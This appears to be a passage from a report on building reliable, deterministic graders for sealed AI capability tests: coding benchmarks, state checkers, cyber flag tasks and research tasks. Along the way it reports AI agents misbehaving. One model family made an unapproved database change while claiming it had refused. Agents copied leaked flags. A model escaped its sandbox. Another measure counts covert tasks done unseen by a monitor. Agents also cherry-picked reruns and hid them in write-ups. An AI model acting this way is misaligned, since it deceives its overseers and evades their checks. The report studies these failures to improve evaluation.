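The share of ordinary passes that are wrong is a separate question. Using AI reviewers, Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches by leading models on DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, and confirmed 12 as wrong. *Veritas* (2026) tested the same benchmark by removing one piece at a time from the reference patches. The table shows how much the result depends on what is counted.

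| Source | Benchmark | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | Passing patches that stronger tests rejected | 2,184 of 11,041 (19.8%) |
| Rajan | SWE-bench Verified | Tasks that accepted a patch written to fool the tests | 11 of 49 (22.4%) |
| Rajan | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | The same | 23 of 100 (23%) |
| Rajan | DeepSWE | The same | 9 of 112 (8.0%) |
| Rajan | DeepSWE | Ordinary passing patches confirmed as wrong | 12 of 1,344 (0.9%) |
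| *Veritas* | DeepSWE | Tasks that gave full marks to an incomplete reference patch | 36 of 106 (34%) |

The 0.9% is a lower bound, because Rajan counted a patch only if it gave a different result on a stated requirement and several reviews agreed that it was wrong. Another audit that Rajan cites, with different models and rules, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts. Nobody yet has a reliable false-positive rate for such tests. The result for SWE-Bench Pro V2 is also worrying, because Rajan sampled the benchmark after the 404 hours of repairs. Those repairs mostly dealt with tests that rejected correct patches. The engineers removed tasks with weak tests when they found them but wrote almost no new tests.

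### Why the same patch can get two verdicts

A grader that runs code should return the same verdict every time, but the verdict also depends on the machine. Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. There are four common causes:

- **Timing.** A busy machine pushes a slow test past its time limit, or two parts of a program finish in an unusual order.
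- **Memory.** The system stops a program that exceeds its limit, even briefly. In SWE-Bench Pro, one testing tool started up to 128 parallel processes on small test files and crashed with the message "no tests ran". Dan and colleagues limited it to four.
- **Network.** Some tests contact a website or download a library while they run.
- **Library versions.** A newer library may rename something that a test refers to. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes a test that failed because it expected a different name for the same type of object, probably after a change of version.

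Flakiness mostly produces false negatives. A task often has many tests, and one spurious failure is enough to lose the point. If each of n tests fails by accident with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of rejecting a correct patch is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a task has 100 tests and each independently fails a correct solution once in 1,000 runs, the solution will fail at least one test in 9.5% of runs. *BeyondSWE* (2026) runs each task's tests five times and discards tasks with unstable results, but a task with this failure rate would pass all five runs 61% of the time and be kept.

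When two grades of the same patch disagree, Dan and colleagues run the tests twice more in clean containers and take the majority of the three clean grades. If every patch had three independent gradings, a majority vote would reduce a 9.5% error rate to 2.5%. It would not correct failures caused by a missing library, because they recur in every run.

The machine also affects the agent's work before grading starts. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands. The same Claude model scored 6 points higher with unlimited resources than when it was strictly limited to each task's recommended resources. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of attempts to 0.5%.

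Raising the memory limit to three times the recommended amount reduced the errors to 2.1% but barely changed the score, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Raising it further added almost 4 points, because agents could then install large libraries and use heavier methods. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. The memory limit is therefore part of the test, and the parties should put it in the contract along with the time limit. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each attempt a set amount of memory and setting the cut-off higher, so that a brief spike doesn't end the attempt.

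Other 2026 measurements point the same way:

- *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that removing the time and memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised scores by 5 to 10 points, mostly because of a handful of tasks.
- *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. Even with the models' random word choice switched off, the standard deviation was more than 1.5 points.
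- *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) had to set aside roughly 27% of Terminal-Bench attempts because of infrastructure failures such as crashes and lost connections.

### Running tests inside an enclave

An enclave solves one of these problems, because attestation keeps the software, including library versions, the same between the rehearsal and the real test. But the enclave doesn't control how busy the machine is or how much memory is free, and it can make the other three problems worse.

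The main issue is network access. A sealed enclave must not let tests connect to outside systems, because the same connection could leak the questions or the model. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, 32 of the 642 tasks download libraries during grading, so Dan and colleagues cut off the network while the agent works and restore it for the tests. Without that connection, those tasks could fail whatever the model wrote, lowering the score by up to 5 points. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a version that runs without a network to prevent cheating. That version leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks, partly because some tests need a connection.

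The usual remedy is to install everything beforehand. *SWE-MiniSandbox* fixed some network failures by running a local copy of the web service that the tests needed. The designer also has to consider solutions other than the reference. According to *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026), some offline graders store the libraries that the reference patch needs. A correct patch that uses a different library could then fail, just as it could under tests that are too narrow. The instructions should list the available libraries and state that there is no network.

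Memory and time are also tighter if the enclave has to hold the model, the agent's containers and the tests. The parties should limit how many tests run at once and rehearse on the same type of machine under the same load. A generous time limit for the tests adds little to the total run time, since it matters only when a program is slow or stuck.

Inside an enclave, the grader itself has to distinguish a faulty patch from a test run that failed for another reason. Outside one, an engineer can do this by seeing "no tests ran" in the log. The grader should record failed tests, timeouts, memory kills and crashes separately, and the enclave should release the total for each. If the infrastructure fails during grading, the grader can rerun the tests on the saved patch. Restarting the agent would give it a second attempt at the task.

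The enclave can also grade two known answers for each task during the real run. The reference patch should pass and an empty patch should fail, which is what happened for every task in SWE-Bench Pro V2. If the reference patch fails, something is wrong with the tests or the machine, and the task shouldn't count.

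## Checking the final state of an environment

Some tasks require an agent to change something, such as a customer's order, a spreadsheet or a computer's settings. A state checker grades these tasks by inspecting what the agent changed. It usually reads stored data, such as database records, files or a log of network requests, rather than running the agent's code as hidden unit tests do.

The checker reads the data because an agent's own account may be false. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested agents on simulated business databases. One task involved a change that needed a committee's approval, so the correct behaviour was to stop and wait. One family of models made the change while saying it had refused. Anyone grading the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal, but the database showed the change.

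### From snapshot to verdict

Khurdi's checker uses no language model. A checker of this kind works in six steps:

1. Load a fresh copy of the starting database, so that nothing remains from an earlier run.
2. Let the agent act until it stops or reaches a limit.
3. Save the whole final state before the software deletes the environment.
4. Match each record with the same record in the starting copy and list every difference.
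5. Drop the differences in fields that may vary, such as the time of the last edit.
6. Compare the remaining differences with those the task allows.

If s₀ is the starting state and s₁ the final state, the checker accepts the run when

Δ(s₀, s₁) ∈ A

where Δ is the list of differences left after step 5 and A is the set of acceptable lists. A has more than one member when correct solutions can leave different end states.

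The list of ignored fields should be short, because the checker can't detect a change in a field it ignores. A designer can build the list by running the same actions twice from the same snapshot and seeing which fields differ. When Khurdi did this, only clock times differed.

### How much of the state to compare

Suppose a customer has three open orders and asks an agent to cancel order 1042 and refund $40. The agent does both, but it also cancels order 1043. The payment system is slow to reply, so the agent sends the refund again.

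| Record | At the start | Target | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1041 | Open | Open | Open |
| Order 1042 | Open | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| Order 1043 | Open | Open | Cancelled |
| Refunds for order 1042 | None | One of $40 | Two of $40 |
| Time of last edit | 09:00 | Ignored | 14:07 |

A selected-field check reads only what the task names. If it looks for a cancelled order 1042 and a $40 refund, it accepts this run because both are present. Whole-state equality rejects the run because it compares everything except the ignored fields with the target. A selected-field check can also catch both mistakes if the designer requires that exactly one order has a new status and exactly one new refund exists.

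Whole-state equality requires a complete target state, and it rejects harmless differences the designer didn't foresee, such as a note on the order explaining the cancellation. It also can't check what the agent tells the customer. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with a target in all 507 of its cases, but 30 of them also need a written rubric for the agent's final message. To keep grading deterministic, a test could instead have the agent choose its explanation from a fixed list.

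Both methods normally give all or nothing, so a score of zero doesn't show whether the agent failed at the first step or the last. Milestones give partial credit. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, divide a task into m subgoals and define progress after step t as

P(t) = (z₁(t) + … + zₘ(t)) / m

where zₖ(t) is 1 if the evidence confirms subgoal k after step t, and 0 otherwise. If the subgoals are to cancel the order, send the refund and notify the customer, an agent that only cancels the order gets 1/3. Progress can also fall, for example if the agent reopens the order. The parties therefore have to decide whether to count the final value or the highest one, which would credit work that the agent later undid.

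A milestone should be something that every correct solution has to reach. "Opened the order page" is a poor choice, because an agent might cancel the order with a single command, without opening that page. Sometimes the intermediate steps are part of the task, and the final state may not show them. *WebPageBench* (2026) handles this by checking events that the web page records during the run.

### Unrequested changes

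Real checkers often miss changes like the second cancelled order. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) took correct runs on the two benchmarks, added a change that nobody had asked for, and graded the result.

Abrich repeated the last action of the correct run in 48 tasks from AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps. In 33 tasks the repeat apparently changed nothing, and in nine the tests rejected it. In the other six it created a duplicate and still passed. Three of these were versions of a task about requesting money from colleagues for a work dinner. The correct run sends three requests and the repeat added a fourth, but the tests didn't count requests. Adding one count to the tests for each type of task made them reject all six duplicates and still accept all six correct runs.

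WorkArena has agents fill in forms in ServiceNow's business software. Its checker reads the required fields and relies on a script in the web page to detect edits to any others. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the script's log of edits. When the checker ran once after submission, it accepted all 36 valid runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field. Comparing the saved record with its defaults might prevent this error, though Abrich didn't test this.

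Both checkers were good at catching missing or wrong work. They rejected 252 of the 261 runs edited to have such errors, and the other nine were correct because the field Abrich had left out already held the right value. Abrich designed the edits after reading the checkers' code, so the results show that the gaps exist but not how often agents encounter them.

Whether an agent should lose the point for an extra change depends on the ability being tested. Stray changes may not matter when testing whether an agent can get into a computer system at all, but they do matter when testing whether it can get in unnoticed.

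Even a good checker assesses only one run at a time, and the behaviour it checks for may not occur in every run. In Khurdi's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 made the unapproved change in 5 of 32 runs. If that is its true rate and the runs are independent, the chance of never seeing the change is 84% with one run, 26% with eight and 7% with 16.

### Correct solutions that nobody foresaw

State checkers also reject correct work, because people can do most computer tasks in several ways. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary desktop software. Its developers spent more than 400 hours checking it before its release in April 2024, and users still reported about 300 problems. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), a team of about ten people then spent roughly two months on repairs. Several problems involved solutions that the developers had not considered:

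- One task asked for a custom background in a code editor. The developers had marked it as impossible, but an agent could do it by installing an extension.
- Another asked the agent to join two data files without specifying what to do with the second file's header row.
- A third asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. The blank line between them could have either spacing.
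- Some spreadsheet tasks rejected formulas that differed from the key but did the same job.

The team mostly changed the checkers to accept more end states or small differences in colour. It also narrowed some instructions, for instance by adding "using only built-in features". Adding end states helps only with solutions somebody has already thought of. Narrowing the instructions makes the checker more reliable, but agents then get no credit for finding a clever way round a limitation.

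The repairs did not catch every error. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 57 runs from OSWorld-Verified that had been scored as failures and judged that eight of them (14%) had succeeded. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 25%. This share is different from the false-negative rate, which is the share of successful runs that are scored as failures.

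The same review found no wrongly rejected runs among 24 failures on WorkArena, the benchmark whose checker accepted all of Abrich's extra fields. Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so their audit could not have found runs that the checker wrongly accepted. A checker that does well in an audit of one kind of error may still do badly on the other.

Gan and colleagues reviewed every failure by GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of websites. They tested four setups that differed in the number of actions allowed and whether the agent received written guidance.

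| Actions allowed | Written guidance | Passes, original grader | Passes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | No | 49 | 58 |
| 15 | Yes | 49 | 61 |
| 25 | No | 43 | 57 |
| 25 | Yes | 51 | 63 |

The review added 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points to each score. If every run the grader accepted was correct, its false-negative rate was between 16% and 25%. The errors also distorted comparisons. Without guidance, the agent appeared to complete six fewer tasks when it was allowed more actions, but after the review the difference was one task.

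### How WebArena Verified replaced the model judge

WebArena-Lite comes from WebArena, a set of 812 tasks whose original grader combined text matching, state checks and a model judge. *WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) audited every task, clarified ambiguous instructions and made the grading deterministic. It replaced substring matching, which accepts any reply that contains the right text, with comparisons suited to each type of data. For tasks that change the website, the new grader checks the site's stored data.

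ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* describes the current version. The agent returns a JSON object with the type of action it took (retrieving data, changing something or only navigating to a page), whether it succeeded, and any data it retrieved. The grader converts values to a standard form, so "Jan" and "January" match. Requiring the agent to report the type of action removes one source of false positives. Under the old rules, an agent asked to find some data could pass by opening the right page and reporting nothing.

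The grader also reads a log of the traffic between the browser and the website, so it can grade an old run again without restarting the website. In an enclave, a grader that crashed could start again from the saved log. Each result includes hashes of the grading code and the tasks, which the parties could compare with the versions they approved.

However, checking traffic logs ties the verdict to one way of doing the task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tested an agent that sends commands directly to a website's programming interface. Some of the new checks didn't suit this agent, so the researchers kept the revised task wording but went back to the original checks of answers and website state. If the parties want to allow any method, the checker should read the stored data.

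The abstract of *WebArena Verified* reports that the changes reduced false negatives by "approximately 11%" for one baseline agent. It doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative reduction, so readers can't tell from the figure how many errors remain. If the old grader rejected 20% of correct runs, a cut of 11 percentage points would leave 9%, but a relative cut of 11% would leave almost 18%.

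### Does the rewritten question test the same ability?

Some of WebArena's questions had no single right answer, so the team rewrote them. In one example from ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, the original task was to give the main criticisms of a product, with the relevant sentences from its reviews. The new task is to give the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer.

Both versions require the agent to find the product and its reviews, but the new one drops the hardest part, which is identifying the main criticisms. To do that, an agent has to read the reviews, recognise complaints that are worded differently and judge which ones matter most. A four-star review may contain a serious complaint, and a one-star review may be titled "Disappointed". A short script could filter reviews by star rating without interpreting their text. ServiceNow describes the change as a shift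 from "subjective summarization to objective retrieval".

The new question is fine for a test of web navigation. It would be a poor substitute in a test of judgment, because the score would measure something else even though the grader would be reliable. To test more of the original ability, a designer could have people read the reviews beforehand and mark the faults each one mentions, such as a weak battery or a loose hinge. The question could then ask which three faults from a fixed list appear in the most reviews. The agent would still have to read and interpret the reviews, while the grader would only compare two sets. This takes more work, and the designer should avoid products where the third and fourth faults are nearly tied.

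### Why a do-nothing agent is the cheapest test

In 2025 a group of researchers drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to find faults like these. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in how seven of them judged outcomes. The checklist has three requirements for state checkers:

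- The target includes every end state that a successful agent could produce.
- The checker also covers parts of the environment that should stay the same.
- The target is complex enough that an agent can't reach it by a trivial or random change.

WebArena and OSWorld failed the second requirement because they checked only the fields relevant to each task. τ-bench, which simulates customer service, met the second requirement because it compares the whole database, but it failed the third. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the rules and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns an empty response also leaves it unchanged, so it passes.

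This do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks. Another trivial agent, which replied with the entire database, scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks, because for some tasks the grader only checked whether the reply contained a piece of text.

A justified refusal and an empty response leave the database in the same state, so comparing more of it would not tell them apart. One remedy is to pair each impossible request with a similar one that can be carried out, and give a point only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that does nothing then scores zero. Without such a remedy, a model that refused every task in a dangerous-capability test would pass each task whose target state matched its starting state.

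A do-nothing test needs no AI model and no reference solution. The designer restores the snapshot, runs the checker immediately and looks at every task that passes. A task may pass because inaction is the right response, because the starting state already meets the target, because data remains from an earlier run, or because the checker returns "pass" when it crashes. Although the test is easy to run, only one of the ten benchmarks had published a result for any trivial agent.

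The do-nothing test misses faults that appear only when an agent acts. Zhu and colleagues found two such faults in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. One type of attack makes a database pause and extracts information from the delay. The checker looked for the pause command in the database's log, but a command can appear there without running. This fault raised scores by 32.5%. Another check was meant to detect when the application had contacted a forbidden server, but the agent could pass by contacting the server directly. Fixing this lowered success rates by 10%.

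The paper reports that the checklist reduced overestimation on CVE-Bench by 33% "in absolute terms", meaning 33 percentage points. In both cases the checker had accepted a sign of an attack without confirming that the attack had worked. To find such faults, a designer needs to test the checker with an agent that leaves the sign without a successful attack.

In a sealed test, the enclave can run the do-nothing agent on every task and release its score beside the model's, much as it can grade an empty patch in a coding test. The designer can test for the other errors by checking that several different correct solutions all pass and that a correct solution with one extra change, such as a second cancelled order, fails.

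## Cyber and AI-research tasks that need no model judge

A state checker is most dependable when the target state is easy to recognise and hard to reach by accident. Many cyberattack tasks meet this condition. An agent that breaks into a computer can bring back a secret stored there, and code can compare it with the original. Much AI research produces results that are just as easy to check, such as the running time of a training program or the accuracy of the model it produces. The grader does not have to read the agent's explanation in either case.

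Cyberattacks are an obvious subject for a dangerous-capability test. Many people, including the leading AI companies, think that self-improving AI systems could also be extremely dangerous (Owen and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

### Secrets, crashes and milestones

In a capture-the-flag contest, the organisers hide a secret string, called a flag, in a computer system. A contestant who submits the right string has shown that they reached it, so the grader only has to check for an exact match. If the flag is 32 random characters from 0 to 9 and a to f, there are 16^32, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possibilities, so guessing it is practically impossible.

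Looking up a flag is easier than guessing it. CAISI, the US government centre that signed the agreement with OpenMined, searched the logs of its own tests for cheating. On Cybench, a set of 40 contest challenges, agents often tried to guess the flag and never succeeded. But GPT-5 solved a challenge using solutions posted online in three cases, and o3 did so in one. CAISI also discovered that agents had found a flag left by mistake in a configuration file.

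An enclave without internet access prevents online searches, but a model may still remember a published flag or find a stray file. Generating a new random flag inside the enclave at the start of each attempt is safer, because neither party knows the flag and no model can have memorised it. The designer still has to check that the agent can't read the new flag without completing the task.

Other tasks require an input that crashes a flawed program. A crash alone is weak evidence because the input may have triggered a different flaw, so the grader can run the input on both the flawed and repaired versions of the program.

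| Version with the flaw | Repaired version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Runs normally | Accept |
| Crashes | Crashes | Reject, because the repair made no difference |
| Runs normally | Either result | Reject, because the input did not trigger the flaw |

This check makes errors when the repair is imperfect. If the repair is incomplete, a correct input may crash both versions, and the grader will reject it. If the repair fixed two flaws at once, the grader will accept an input that triggers the wrong one. Some crashes occur only occasionally, so the grader should run each version several times and apply a fixed rule to the results.

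Longer tasks take place on a cyber range, a simulated network of several computers. The UK AI Security Institute uses ranges to test models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions the institute among the testers of the April 2026 version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A designer can put a different random secret at each stage of a range, so exact matching shows how far an agent got.

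Milestones are useful because few agents finish a long chain. Suppose a range has eight stages that must be completed in order, and an agent completes each stage it reaches with probability p. The agent finishes the range with probability p⁸, and the average number of stages it completes is p + p² + … + p⁸.

| Chance of completing each stage | Chance of finishing | Average stages completed |
|---|---|---|
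| 50% | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 17% | 3.3 |
| 90% | 43% | 5.1 |

A pass-or-fail score would show almost no progress until agents were quite capable. Milestones show earlier progress, but a fault in the second stage would prevent every agent from reaching the six after it. The parties can guard against this by also starting some attempts from later stages. They also have to decide how to score an agent that skips a stage by finding a shorter route, since counting secrets would penalise it and scoring by the furthest stage reached would not.

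### Four exploit tests in a system card

A system card describes a model and the tests its developer ran before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, reports four tests of whether a model can write exploits, which are programs or inputs that use a flaw to gain control that the software should not allow. Anthropic ran all four tests on Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off.

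| Test | Task | What the grader checks | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome | Which of 16 capabilities the exploit demonstrates | 11.80 capabilities per attempt on average |
| OSS-Fuzz | Find and exploit flaws in open-source software, from about 830 starting points | The severity of the result, in steps of 0.2 up to 1 | Above zero in 78.7% of trials, and the top grade on 17 targets |
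| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into a working exploit | 1 point for copying a secret, 0.5 for partial control | Full exploits in 245 of 250 trials |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in applications, V8 and the Linux kernel | A newly generated flag, then a model judge | More exploits than Mythos 5 |

ExploitBench uses code to grade a complicated attack on 16 capabilities, which range from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. The grader issues challenges that the exploit must answer and repeats them with the program's memory arranged differently each time, so an exploit that relies on a memorised location fails. This resembles testing a formula at several random points.

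Anthropic ran each of the 41 flaws five times in each of two setups, for 410 runs in total. In one setup, the software prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early, which raised the average number of capabilities from 11.80 to 12.61. The parties to a sealed test should therefore agree on any such prompts in advance.

Across both setups, Mythos 5.1 gained full control in 222 runs. Each flaw had ten runs, so those successes could have come from as few as 23 flaws or from all 41. An enclave should therefore also release the number of flaws the model exploited at least once. Another of Anthropic's measures uses three randomly chosen trials for each flaw, so the parties would have to fix which trials are chosen or use all of them.

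The enclave should release the number of OSS-Fuzz results at each grade, because an average would hide how often each model earned the top grade. Mythos 5.1 scored above zero about as often as Mythos 5 (80.0%) and Opus 5 (79.4%), but it earned the top grade on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. A simple crash earns 0.2, so five crashes add as much to the total as one complete takeover, even though a takeover is far more dangerous.

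The Firefox test has the opposite problem. Mythos 5.1 scores 98.0%, so the test can hardly distinguish it from a stronger model. Mythos 5 wrote full exploits in 88.4% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Earlier in the year, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Epoch AI describes the same difficulty in the first comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, where models were close to the maximum on many benchmarks. ExploitBench and ExploitGym later revealed the gap between the two models.

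Each trial starts from one of 50 categories of crash, but part of the task is to survey the available crashes and choose a promising one. Many trials may therefore have used the same flaw, so the 98.0% doesn't mean that Mythos 5.1 can exploit 98% of the crashes. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so even a full score doesn't show that the model could take over an ordinary copy of Firefox.

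### Did the agent use the intended flaw?

In ExploitGym, an agent sometimes captures the flag through a flaw other than the one in the task, so a model judge reads the agent's work and confirms which flaw it used. Anthropic had each model judge its own exploits. On CVE-Bench, CAISI also found that several models produced the required effect without exploiting the intended flaw.

That arrangement would not suit parties who distrust each other. A lenient judge would inflate the score, and a model trained to look harmless could reject its own successes. The parties can leave out the judge if they only want to know whether the model can break in, since breaking in by an unintended route is also a dangerous ability.

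If it matters whether the agent used the intended flaw, the grader can replay the saved exploit on a copy of the target with only that flaw repaired. An exploit that still captures a fresh flag must have used another route. A failed replay doesn't prove that the agent used the intended flaw, because the repair may have moved things in memory that the exploit relied on.

### What a captured flag leaves out

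A captured flag shows that the model compromised the target, but not whether anyone would have noticed. LinuxArena, a separate test reported in the system card, measures how often a model completes a covert task without a monitor detecting it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% of the time with it. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, so the result depends on another model's judgment.

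A deterministic alternative is to run intrusion-detection software with fixed rules on a cyber range and count the alerts. An experienced defender might still notice things the rules miss. An agent could also avoid alerts by doing very little, so the grader should count an attempt without alerts as a success only if the agent captured the flag.

Measuring reliability requires repeated attempts. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success in five, since 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.83. The 83% may be the relevant figure if an attacker can retry freely, but the 30% is the relevant one if the attacker gets a single chance. The parties can have the enclave release both figures.

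Anthropic's risk categories also cover abilities that these tests don't measure. Its higher cyber tier requires a model to run whole operations autonomously, develop new methods of attack and adapt to keep its access. None of the four graders checks whether a model can keep its access after defenders respond. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier but wrote that the model was getting closer to the higher one.

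The parties to a sealed cyber test also need to record the model's safeguards in the attested software, because a hash of the weights doesn't cover them. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have identical weights, so their hashes would match. Their scores would still differ greatly, because Fable's safeguards pass most cyber requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

An agent could also attack the grader. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 used a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside its environment, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. An agent that can do this in a sealed test might find the flags or change its score. The grader and any flags the agent hasn't yet earned should be on a separate machine or in a separate enclave, and the agent should be able to send the grader only a short string.

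### Research tasks scored by measurement

In many AI-research tasks, an agent tries to improve a number, such as a program's running time or a model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors) or accuracy on held-out data (examples the agent never saw). *ResearchGym* (2026), for instance, gives agents working research code and uses objective measures to score what they produce.

For a speed task, the grader runs the agent's program on a clean machine and calculates

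speed-up = original time / new time

It awards this score only if the new program still meets a quality threshold, since otherwise a program that did no work would win. The grader has to time the program with its own clock, because an agent could alter a timer inside the program.

Running times vary even when the program doesn't change, so these graders are not strictly deterministic. Suppose a training run takes 100 seconds with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. If the grader times the old and new programs n times each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

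2 × √(2/n) seconds

With five runs of each program, the standard error of the measured improvement is about 1.3 seconds, so a 5-second improvement would stand out, but a 1-second improvement could easily be noise. With 200 runs of each, the standard error falls to 0.2 seconds. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* used 200 runs per solution to time programs that train an image classifier to 94% accuracy. As the paper's title indicates, Fable also excelled at specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose.

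Repeating the measurement doesn't help if the agent reports only its best result. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten independent runs will typically be about 1.5 points above the average. The grader should retrain the final method several times with new random seeds and average the scores. It should also test the resulting models on secret data, since an agent that can check its score on the same data hundreds of times can fit its choices to that data.

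Evaluators can also use tasks with measurable results to test how much a model helps people. In a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR randomly assigned participants to use Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that participants with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Code could grade every script, but a study of one task cannot show whether the benefit would be similar on other tasks.

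### METR's tasks with checkable answers

METR also measures how long a task a model can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the method begins with estimates of how long each task takes a human expert. METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. A curve of this kind has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the chance of success is 50%.

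In METR's original results, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that take people far longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

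If k were 1, for example, a model with an eight-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person two hours and on a third of those that take 16 hours. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can reliably do every eight-hour job. The human time also only measures difficulty, and the model may finish much faster or slower.

Models did worse on METR's tasks that called for judgment. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

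The difference may partly reflect how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, which is easiest when code can check success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have accelerated where answers are harder to check. A test with only code-graded tasks therefore measures models on the work they are likely to do best.

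METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2, a newer Anthropic model, to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on the model's performance on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task based on training a small language model quickly. Yet METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. The assessment also used information from Anthropic's staff, which a sealed test that releases only scores would not provide.

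### When the write-up and the measurement disagree

Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. Owen and Bye report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and had no internet access. Their task was to beat a strong existing method. The comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes and which neither agent had seen. The share of the human improvement that an agent achieved is

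(agent's score − starting score) / (SDPO's score − starting score)

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from improvements outside the task's scope. When Epoch AI compared methods after similar running times and excluded those improvements, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

Both agents made their work look better in their write-ups than it was. They had repeated almost identical training runs and kept results that were higher by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both agents also exaggerated how new the methods were.

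Anyone grading the write-ups would have overestimated both agents, whereas the researchers could check measured scores. Code can compare two methods after the same running time and retrain them with new seeds, but the researchers had to examine the agents' work to decide which gains were in scope and whether an idea was new.

Newer models made novelty harder to judge. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which had probably been in its training data, and did not acknowledge the source. A grader that measured only performance would give the same credit for remembering a method as for inventing it. Secret held-out data doesn't solve this, because the agent has memorised the method rather than the answers. The designer needs a comparison method that the model could not have seen, which becomes difficult once the method is published.

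A model that makes a genuine improvement has still done only part of a researcher's work. The task's designer has already chosen the problem, the measure and the starting code, while researchers must also decide which problems are worth pursuing and when to abandon an idea. When Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace its researchers, it relied most heavily on its staff's daily experience with the model. A sealed test can measure how well a model optimises a stated target, but a finding of low risk from automated research would need other evidence too.

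| Task | Deterministic check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Break into a system | Match a newly generated secret | The route, and whether a defender would notice |
| Trigger a known flaw | Run the input on the faulty and repaired versions | Whether an attacker could gain control |
| Cross a simulated network | Match a secret for each stage | Whether the agent could keep its access |
| Make a program faster | Time repeated runs and check quality | Whether the agent could choose a worthwhile problem |
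| Improve a trained model | Retrain with new seeds and test on secret data | Whether the method is new |

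## Biological, chemical, nuclear and persuasion tasks

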